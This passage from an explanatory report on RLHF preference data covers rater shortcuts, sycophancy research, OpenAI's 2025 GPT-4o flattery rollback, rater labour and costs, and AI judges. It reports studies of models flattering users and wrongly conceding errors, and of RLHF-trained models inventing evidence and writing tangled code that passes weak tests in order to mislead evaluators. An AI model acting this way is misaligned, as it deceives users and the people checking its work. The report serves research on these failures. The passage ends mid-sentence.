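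Raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were mainly checking for copying, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful. The researchers had been collecting choices continuously while the model trained, which made the habit hard to notice in time.

Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained model reduced the copying but did not improve the raters' judgements. The resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for posts and 30% for articles, but just 11 of its 30 post summaries and 20 of its 30 article summaries were accurate. Raters still preferred the copying model's summaries about three quarters of the time or more.

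Training raters more closely seems to have worked better in the 2020 project. Stiennon and colleagues also checked that their models weren't succeeding just by copying. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the raters, because the project also used much larger models and started reinforcement learning from models already trained by imitation.

### Flattery

AI assistants often agree with users who are wrong, praise work because the user wrote it, or apologise for correct answers. Researchers call this sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer and asked if it was sure.

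Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters' choices encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the raters' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

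An answer's agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that raters would prefer it. The effect was modest. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. But a policy can learn to agree with users on every prompt, so a small advantage in each comparison can still have a large effect on its behaviour.

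A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. In each, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared a truthful answer with a persuasive one that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. This was a severe test, because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

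People did the same task without internet access, with five judging each pair. They usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they chose the agreeing answer, it was because they didn't know enough to tell a true explanation from a convincing false one. The answer wasn't flattering them, since they weren't the users who held the misconceptions. For errors like these, giving raters sources to check or hiring people who know the subject should help more than telling them to resist flattery.

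Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the reward model. Before each conversation it scored, they inserted a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Best-of-N produced less sycophantic answers with this change, but fell well short of its results with an ideal scorer that always scored truthful answers higher. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the answers chosen using the ideal scorer were sycophantic, compared with about 75% using the ordinary reward model. The language model had therefore often written a truthful answer that the ordinary reward model did not score highest.

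Preference data are only part of the cause of sycophancy, which was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. Two forms of it increased during that training, but best-of-N with the same reward model reduced two forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. So raters don't always reward flattery, and a developer who penalised all agreement would also penalise many good answers.

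### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company later said its changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. While a paid rater reads somebody else's conversation, a user who gives a thumbs-up has just received the praise and has not yet acted on the advice. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

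OpenAI's checks missed the problem for related reasons. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, says that testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had liked it in A/B tests, which compare people's responses to two versions of a product. Those tests relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal, so they were likely to count flattery as an improvement.

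Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o gave users a less flattering model right away, but it didn't make thumbs-up ratings any safer to train on. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would also refine its training and its standing instructions to the model to steer it away from sycophancy. The episode also suggests the simpler precaution of testing for flattery separately and not releasing a model that does badly, even if users like it.

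### What trained assessors notice

Users can miss a consequential difference between answers even when someone asks them to look for it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, generated about 9,000 replies to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They used GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, and gave it no role, the role of a close friend or the role of a therapist. They then separated three things a supportive reply can do:

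- Soothe: comfort the person and treat their feelings as understandable.
- Reframe: offer another way to see the situation.
- Endorse: agree with the person's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame.

Both roles made the replies more soothing. But the "friend" endorsed the user's view more and reframed it less than the model with no role, while the "therapist" did the opposite. If someone wrote that their sister ruined a party on purpose, both might reply equally warmly, but only the "therapist" would be likely to suggest that the sister had another motive.

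Ordinary raters found the different versions about equally helpful and desirable. When Chi and colleagues asked them specifically whether replies endorsed the user's account, the raters, by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained assessors had both identified, and correctly cleared 86% of the replies that didn't endorse. If 30 of 100 replies endorsed the user's account, these raters would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others.

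The study doesn't show that endorsement harms people. It covers only the first reply in each conversation, and sometimes the user's account is accurate. But a developer who trained on these raters' overall preferences would have no reliable signal for or against a behaviour that clinicians consider important.

One remedy is to ask about separate criteria and then decide how much each should count. Cao and colleagues had seven people judge 21 pairs of answers on which AI judges disagreed. The seven mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. They agreed on which answer was better only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on which answer had more of a particular quality, such as detail.

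The researchers then used 21 AI judges to test the effect of changing the weights. Each judge compared answers on 87 qualities, and the researchers used reference labels to fit a formula for how much each quality should count. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved. A developer could use such weights to stop length or agreement with the user from counting in an answer's favour.

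This works only if the judgements of each quality are sound, and those that matter most may be the least reliable. When two AI judges chose different winners, they agreed about which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 85.9% across all qualities. The labels can also contain the biases the developer wants to remove, and learning weights from them then restores those biases. Chi and colleagues' ordinary raters missed 40% of endorsements despite being asked about them separately, so raters also need to have learned to recognise what they are being asked about.

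### Persuasive errors

If raters reward answers that seem correct, training may teach a policy to seem correct more often without being correct more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using ordinary RLHF methods and tasks with known answers. They did nothing to encourage deception, unlike most earlier experiments, which set out to make a model deceptive.

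In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

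| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Approval rose after RLHF, although the models became barely more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people misjudged 58.5% of outputs after RLHF, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They used all the available time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before RLHF, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

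The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued consistently for wrong answers. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students relied more on tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a student wrote. In one example, one of these programs passed only 26.8% of the task's official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the student's first test.

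The programming result needs some care. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest official tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as people matched each other, but it gave the policy an unusually simple shortcut. The reading results don't have this weakness.

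Rewarding actual correctness instead improved accuracy, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem came from the feedback, not from reinforcement learning itself. This remedy is possible only when answers can be checked.

Where people still have to judge, a developer can give them more time or an AI critic that points out possible errors. Wen and colleagues didn't try either. They note that others have developed AI critics, automatic test writers and debates between models, but have seldom tested them on errors that mislead people. An automatic test writer looks promising for programs, because the official tests, about 34 per problem, caught errors that the students' few tests missed. Automated help looks less promising for essays and arguments, where an AI critic may also be persuasive but wrong.

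Reading a model's internal activity didn't solve the problem either. In earlier work, one such detector had identified deliberately planted faults almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these naturally learned ones.

### Familiarity and sameness

Raters may also prefer what sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence for this from Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper introducing verbalized sampling. When two answers were equally correct, raters tended to choose the one that a language model gave a higher probability before any preference training. This is called typicality bias because such text is typical of what people write.

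The formula for the best RLHF policy shows how a slight bias can grow. Suppose raters' scores equal true quality plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the starting model's probability for the output. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,\text{quality}(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the KL weight. Take two equally good jokes that the starting model tells 60% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 4, and the policy tells the more common joke 84% of the time. More comparisons won't correct this, because a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly will also reproduce their bias.

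There is evidence that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety while DPO reduced it. After such training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test produced answers that all meant the same thing. This is a fault when the request is for a story, though not when a question has one right answer.

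Typicality bias can't explain all of this sameness. A small KL weight and Borda's tendency to favour bland compromises can both narrow a model's outputs, even if raters don't prefer familiar text. Some repeated patterns come directly from the training text. Hamilton and Mimno, whose work the same paper cites, traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training.

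Verbalized sampling is meant to recover variety without retraining the model. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Asking for a list makes the model produce alternatives to the most typical joke, which it tends to return when asked for only one. The technique doesn't remove the bias from the policy, and it depends on the model giving sensible probabilities.

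Developers can also train for variety directly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' outputs are too uniform and others' are too varied, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring both closer to the variety in a target set of texts. Later preference training could reduce variety again, so developers who want varied fiction also need to measure it after the last stage of training.

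## The people who do the comparing

When OpenAI's researchers surveyed the raters on their 2020 summarization project, 21 replied. About 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and the others came from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Two thirds were under 40, and about 85% had a university degree. The survey was voluntary, so the raters who didn't reply may have differed from those who did.

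Some of the raters came from the companies Scale and Lionbridge, and the researchers paid all the raters by the hour. The work required care and good English but no special knowledge, since about two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships.

### From general raters to specialists

Developers now also pay for specialist knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists who train AI models for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, sometimes for $150 an hour or more. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

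*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), draws on interviews with more than 30 workers in this industry. The reporter traces the demand for specialists to developers' fear that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever, but they weren't reliable enough for professional work. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so developers began paying professionals to define good work in their own fields, mostly by writing rubrics.

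Data companies have since advertised for chefs, archivists, private investigators and wildlife conservation scientists. One company advertised for an expert in North American teenagers' humour who could explain the jokes in clear, logical language. Few people can do this, which is why developers turned to comparisons for qualities like humour.

Comparing and rating outputs is now one of many jobs in the industry. Some workers write ideal answers or look for requests that a model will get wrong. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recorded conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped.

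Several of the people interviewed had lost earlier work to AI. Ernest's tutoring company had replaced him with a chatbot. Chris used to write episodes of a television show, but its producers later drafted them with ChatGPT. The wider job market also pushes people towards this work. In August 2025, the job site Handshake found that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Handshake also began connecting job seekers with AI training work that year.

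Developers are therefore more likely to get the judgement of professionals who are short of work than of busy ones. That judgement isn't necessarily worse. Chris knows award-winning producers and directors who support their families through this work.

### Who hires raters

Developers often buy this work from data companies, so a rater may be several steps removed from the people whose model they are training. Katya, who asked a reporter to use a pseudonym, answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. The advertisement led her to the data company Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and had to install monitoring software. Her managers never told her whose AI she was training and referred to the customer only as "the client".

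One Mercor agreement lets workers say little more than that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that, on public forums, they invent second code names for projects. If a project is called Raven, for example, they may call it Poe.

This secrecy makes it harder to judge well, because a rater who doesn't know the product has to guess who will use it and what they will want.

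Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service that matched technology companies with engineers overseas. It switched to supplying professionals to produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. Its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, and in 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. Another company, Surge AI, says its experts include lawyers who argue before the US Supreme Court and musicians with gold records.

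Scale AI, one of the companies that supplied raters in 2020, now runs a freelance platform called Outlier. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, reports that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers and that its clients include Meta, OpenAI and Google. Mercor's figure is about 30,000 professionals a week. Outlier's total probably includes many people who work only occasionally, so these figures don't show which company does more work.

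The companies recruit in many countries, but their records of where raters live may be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement promised free training and guaranteed earnings, and showed a picture of an Outlier dashboard. A developer who pays for raters in Germany may get judgements from people elsewhere. This may not matter much for general taste, since Prolific found that country and other demographic differences explained little of it. It matters more when raters need to know a dialect or a country's laws.

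### What raters earn

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), wrote it with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

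About two thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $11.76 for each hour at the computer. Workers also complained of unpaid training.

The survey is small, and its organisers want to improve these workers' conditions, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. It also covers data workers in general, including people who rate search results. But it asks workers what they earn, which job advertisements can't show.

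Advertised rates are often much higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the job boards of data companies and found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the median for mathematics and science was $90. The highest and lowest company medians in four fields, for roles in any country, were far apart:

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
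|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Location explains only some of these gaps. Even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying company typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same category of work. The categories are broad, so one company may be looking for experienced surgeons and another for nursing students.

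Workers also can't tell from an hourly rate how many hours a company will provide. A specialist on $50 an hour would need to work 29 hours a week for about 16 weeks to earn $22,620, the median worker's annual earnings in the union's survey.

Complaints about pay also come from outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft against the outsourcing companies that manage this work. It follows John, from Brighton in England, who saw an Outlier advertisement in December 2024 while looking for extra income before starting a PhD in literature.

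### What 100,000 comparisons cost

The labour cost of a set of comparisons is

$$\text{cost} = N \times k \times \frac{t}{60} \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $k$ the number of judgements per pair, $t$ the minutes each judgement takes and $w$ the hourly pay. Suppose a judgement takes four minutes and a rater earns $50 an hour. One judgement for each of 100,000 pairs then takes about 6,700 hours and costs about $333,000. That is a little over three years of full-time work for one person. Three judgements per pair would take 20,000 hours and cost $1 million.

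The time a comparison takes depends mostly on how much there is to read. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to judge a pair of short video clips. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to compare two long answers to deliberately difficult requests, such as designing a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took only 455 seconds, probably because they had already done the slow part, which was reading.

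Expert work isn't always slower. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents written by an AI model. They took a median of 1.92 minutes to make a comparison and 4.73 minutes to score one document against a rubric. The organisers valued time at $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company.

A budget based on that median would probably be too low. Each lawyer compared all three pairings of the same three documents, so they had already read both documents before the last comparison. Some judgements also took much longer than the median. Across comparisons and rubric scores, the lawyers spent an average of about 4.8 minutes per judgement, while the average of the two medians is only 3.3 minutes.

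With these measured times and different rates of pay, the cost of 100,000 pairs varies almost tenfold:

| Work and pay | Minutes per judgement | Hours, one judgement per pair | Cost, one judgement | Cost, three judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time, $15 an hour | 4 | 6,667 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Assumed time, $50 an hour | 4 | 6,667 | $333,000 | $1.0 million |
| Long answers, $15 an hour | 7 | 11,639 | $175,000 | $524,000 |
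| Long answers, $50 an hour | 7 | 11,639 | $582,000 | $1.7 million |
| Legal documents, $125 an hour | 1.92 | 3,200 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Legal documents, $300 an hour | 1.92 | 3,200 | $960,000 | $2.9 million |

The $15 rate is the median in the union's survey, and $300 is Surge AI's median advertised rate for law, medicine and finance. The seven-minute rows use the exact figure of 419 seconds.

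Earlier estimates were lower. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the cost of a human comparison at $0.67, using Google Cloud's list price for sorting text into categories. At that price, 100,000 comparisons cost $67,000, but at $50 an hour, $0.67 buys only 48 seconds of a rater's time. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives a price of 6.3 yuan for three judgements of a pair, or a little under $90,000 for 100,000 pairs.

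Large developers have spent much more. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for its Llama 2 model. At $50 an hour and four minutes per judgement, that would pay for 2.4 million judgements if all of it went to raters.

In practice, the data company takes a share of the money, and somebody has to train the raters and check their work. As Lambert says, buyers also discard much of the early work on a typical contract. The table therefore shows roughly what the judging alone costs, and the developer's bill will be higher.

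### Sudden starts and stops

Katya's first project for Mercor paid well and she enjoyed it, but it stopped two days after she joined. A few days later a manager announced that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat.

On Katya's next project, managers would announce new tasks on Slack, a workplace chat service, half an hour before they appeared. She said people dropped everything and rushed at the tasks "like piranhas" until none were left. She soon began leaving dinner when she heard a notification. A later project was almost the same as her first, but each task was harder and she earned $8 an hour less.

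Nearly all the workers interviewed said that as a project went on, managers asked for more in less time, cut the pay and replaced people who couldn't keep up.

The way developers train models probably explains some of this instability. Raters need to judge a policy's latest outputs, so a developer may want many comparisons quickly and then none until the next round of training. Finishing 100,000 four-minute comparisons in one week would take about 230 people working 29 hours each. Three or four people could do the same work in a year, but by then the policy would have changed.

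A developer could still make the work steadier by running smaller rounds more often or by paying raters to stay available. OpenAI's researchers kept good raters throughout the 2020 project, which also saved them from training new people for every batch.

### Monitoring and complaints

Mercor's workers use a program called Insightful, which times their work to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. Managers may deduct time that the program classifies as unproductive, and workers who stop typing for a few minutes get a message asking whether they have been working. This monitoring is poorly suited to comparisons, which are mostly reading, because someone who reads two long answers carefully may type nothing for seven minutes.

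Chris worried that managers would remove him for being slow, so he turned the program off while reading instructions. When he ran over the limit for a task, he turned it off again and finished without pay. This unrecorded work also makes the company's records unreliable. If a rater records three minutes but works for four, a $50 hourly rate is really $37.50, and a manager who looks only at the records may decide that three minutes is enough for everyone.

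The company says it needs the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI, which its contracts forbid.

Monitoring has also led to legal complaints in Europe. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026) reported that they concern how Outlier tracks its workers. According to Bot Mutiny, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers follow a worker and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session.

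Noyb also objects to identity checks in which workers send identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona. Noyb says Outlier repeated these checks without explaining why. It wants regulators to fine Scale AI and examine how the platform assigns tasks.

Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator had found wrongdoing by early November.

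The black market in accounts gives Scale AI a good reason to check who is working, but a weaker reason to record their work every few seconds. A worker's agreement to be recorded also means less if they can't get the job without agreeing.

American workers have emphasised organising more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want AI companies and their contractors to respect workers' rights to act together and bargain over their conditions. They see confidentiality agreements as an obstacle, because workers may break them by speaking publicly about their jobs.

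### How working conditions affect the choices

More than half of the surveyed US workers who had a time target for each task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. Raters who are rushed or undertrained may rely on whatever they can judge quickly, such as length, a confident tone or, as Ziegler and colleagues suspected of some of their raters, whether a sentence is copied.

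Raters also learn less when nobody explains why their work was rejected. Chris would see a colleague mention on Slack that a difficult task had taken too long, and by the next day that person would be gone. The remaining workers could learn from this to work fast, but not how to judge better.

Time pressure can also lead workers to use AI. One worker had to write requests about retail that a model would fail to answer. Managers cut her time for each task from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring program and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests too difficult for them. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written.

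Data companies dismiss people for using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who had worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. One said that companies let people go for using AI "all the time". Another, who found no joy in the job and had wanted "a little boost", admitted to using AI and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

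Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it hires experts for their own judgement, invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Neither the company's reply nor the interviews show how common it is for contractors to use AI this way.

When raters use AI to make comparisons, the developer pays for human judgement but gets a chatbot's. Checking agreement rates may not reveal this. Suppose any two honest raters agree on 72% of pairs, but 20% of the workforce secretly copies one chatbot, whose choices match each honest rater's 70% of the time. The copiers always agree with each other, so a copier will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 76% of the time, compared with 71.6% for an honest rater. If the developer removed the raters with the lowest agreement, it would tend to keep the copiers.

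OpenAI's contractors rely on people to spot AI use. Their instructions forbid automatic detection tools because these are unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and they judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Reviewers are not allowed to tell workers what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

But an honest worker whose style resembles a chatbot's can't find out what went wrong either. Speed is a particular problem for workers, because managers may remove them for being slow and reviewers may suspect them for being fast.

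A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about deliberately damaging the data by choosing at random or picking the worst answer. The contractor had at first felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That is probably true of one person in a large project, but it would be less true if many others did the same, especially since reversed choices do twice the damage of random ones. The other raters may also help less than the contractor thinks, because when each pair gets only one judgement, no other answer directly corrects a false one.

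### The users whose chats raters read

Raters who judge real conversations may learn private things about the people who wrote them. On the OpenAI project that Cox described in September 2026, contractors don't see usernames, and a program called Privacy Filter is meant to remove personal information before a conversation reaches them. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and indirect references to a person.

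Contractors sometimes see summaries of a user's past chats, which can include where the user may live. OpenAI instructs them to report any personal information they come across, but by then they have already read it.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that these users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their conversations. In some prompts, users ask ChatGPT to keep what they have written to itself, which supports this view. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models.

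Monitoring could make the problem worse. If a data company's software records the screen of someone who is reading a user's conversation, it creates another copy of that conversation.

Stronger filtering would protect users better, but it can remove details that raters need. A rater can't tell whether advice about a medicine is safe if the filter has deleted any mention of the user's illness. Developers could instead ask users for permission to show a conversation to a rater, or pay people to write realistic requests. Both options give users more control. But users who agree to share a conversation may have problems that are less sensitive than those of users who refuse, and invented requests may leave out the details that make real ones hard to answer.

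## Substitutes for paid human comparisons

Paid comparisons are slow and expensive, and a developer needs new ones whenever the policy changes. Developers therefore look for cheaper sources of the same information. The table lists four of them and the human judgement each still needs.

| Substitute | What goes in | What comes out | What it saves | Human judgement it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
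| AI judges | Two outputs, with an instruction or written principles | A choice | Almost all the rating time | The principles, and human choices to check the judge against |
| Rubrics | An output and an expert's list of criteria | A grade | Rating time, once the list exists | The choice of criteria and their weights |
| Users | Choices that people make while using a chatbot | Preference data | Raters' pay | The users' own care and taste |
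| Community records | Citations, votes or reviews | Pairs with a winner | Any new judging | Many past decisions to cite or vote |

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that compares two outputs for the same prompt and picks one as better. A developer can train on its choices in the same way as on a human rater's, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

An AI judge can simply be asked which of two answers is better. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, uses written principles instead. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and learns to imitate the rewritten versions. An AI judge then compares pairs of new answers against the same principles, and its choices help to train a reward model. In the original project, AI supplied the comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness.

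Anyone can read and criticise a written principle, unlike a standard that is only implicit in thousands of choices. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm, so the model applies a notion of harm it learned from human writing and often from earlier human comparisons.

AI comparisons cost far less than human ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens. If a comparison takes 2,000 tokens, 100,000 comparisons cost about $500, or $1,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The same number of human comparisons, at four minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost about $333,000. Whether to use an AI judge therefore depends on whether its choices are good enough.

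### When a model may replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model matches a group of human raters as well as a member of the group does. This is fairer than requiring an AI judge to always agree with the raters, since they don't always agree with each other. The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have judged.

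The test leaves out one rater, say Ana. For each pair, it counts how many of the remaining raters made the same choice as Ana and how many made the same choice as the model. Whichever matches more of them does better on that pair, and both get credit for a tie. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ be the share of pairs on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model. The model beats Ana if there is statistically significant evidence that

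$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test repeats this with each rater left out in turn and corrects for running several tests at once. A model passes if it beats at least half the raters.

Suppose that on 100 pairs Ana and the model tie 80 times, the model does better 8 times and Ana does better 12 times. The model does at least as well as Ana on a 0.88 share of the pairs, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 0.92, so Ana is slightly ahead. With an allowance of 0.2, the model still passes comfortably, because the gap of 0.04 is 3.6 standard errors below the allowance. With an allowance of 0.1, the gap is only 1.3 standard errors below it, and the model fails. The same choices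 could therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker. A pass means that the model is good enough for its price, not that it judges as well as a person.

The test also favours majority answers. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the task is to choose a category, a model that always gives the raters' most popular answer gets a perfect score. A developer who wants to preserve a 60–40 split among raters therefore needs a different test.

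Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two conversations with chatbots. Of the ten tasks, this is the most like the comparisons used in RLHF. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old.

The original test requires the same raters to judge every item, but in most preference data they don't. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test draws three human judgements of each item at random and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. It then replaces one of the three judgements with the model's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this many times with new random draws. The model passes if the evidence shows that the replacement increases disagreement,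 measured as one minus alpha, by less than 10%.

This makes the test stricter where people agree. If alpha is 0.90 for people alone, the test allows it to fall only to 0.89 when the model joins, whereas an alpha of 0.30 may fall to 0.23. When people hardly agree, the test becomes too easy. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

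The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. Every model passed at judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasion, where replacing one person with a model lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 at best. High human agreement didn't guarantee a pass. In a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, and replacing one person with the best model lowered it to 0.61.

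Most of the datasets in which people chose between AI outputs, such as two generated images or two synthetic voices, had an alpha below 0.2. Passing on these datasets shows only that a model can replace people who barely agree with each other. For these tasks, the developer should first find out why people disagree.

### Where AI judges fail

Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges, including several released in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, but it was only 0.51, even though the model matched the experts' choices on 85% of pairs. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two choices were equally common. The 85% excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while the kappa seems to include them, so some of the gap probably comes from models and experts disagreeing about when two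 answers are equally good.

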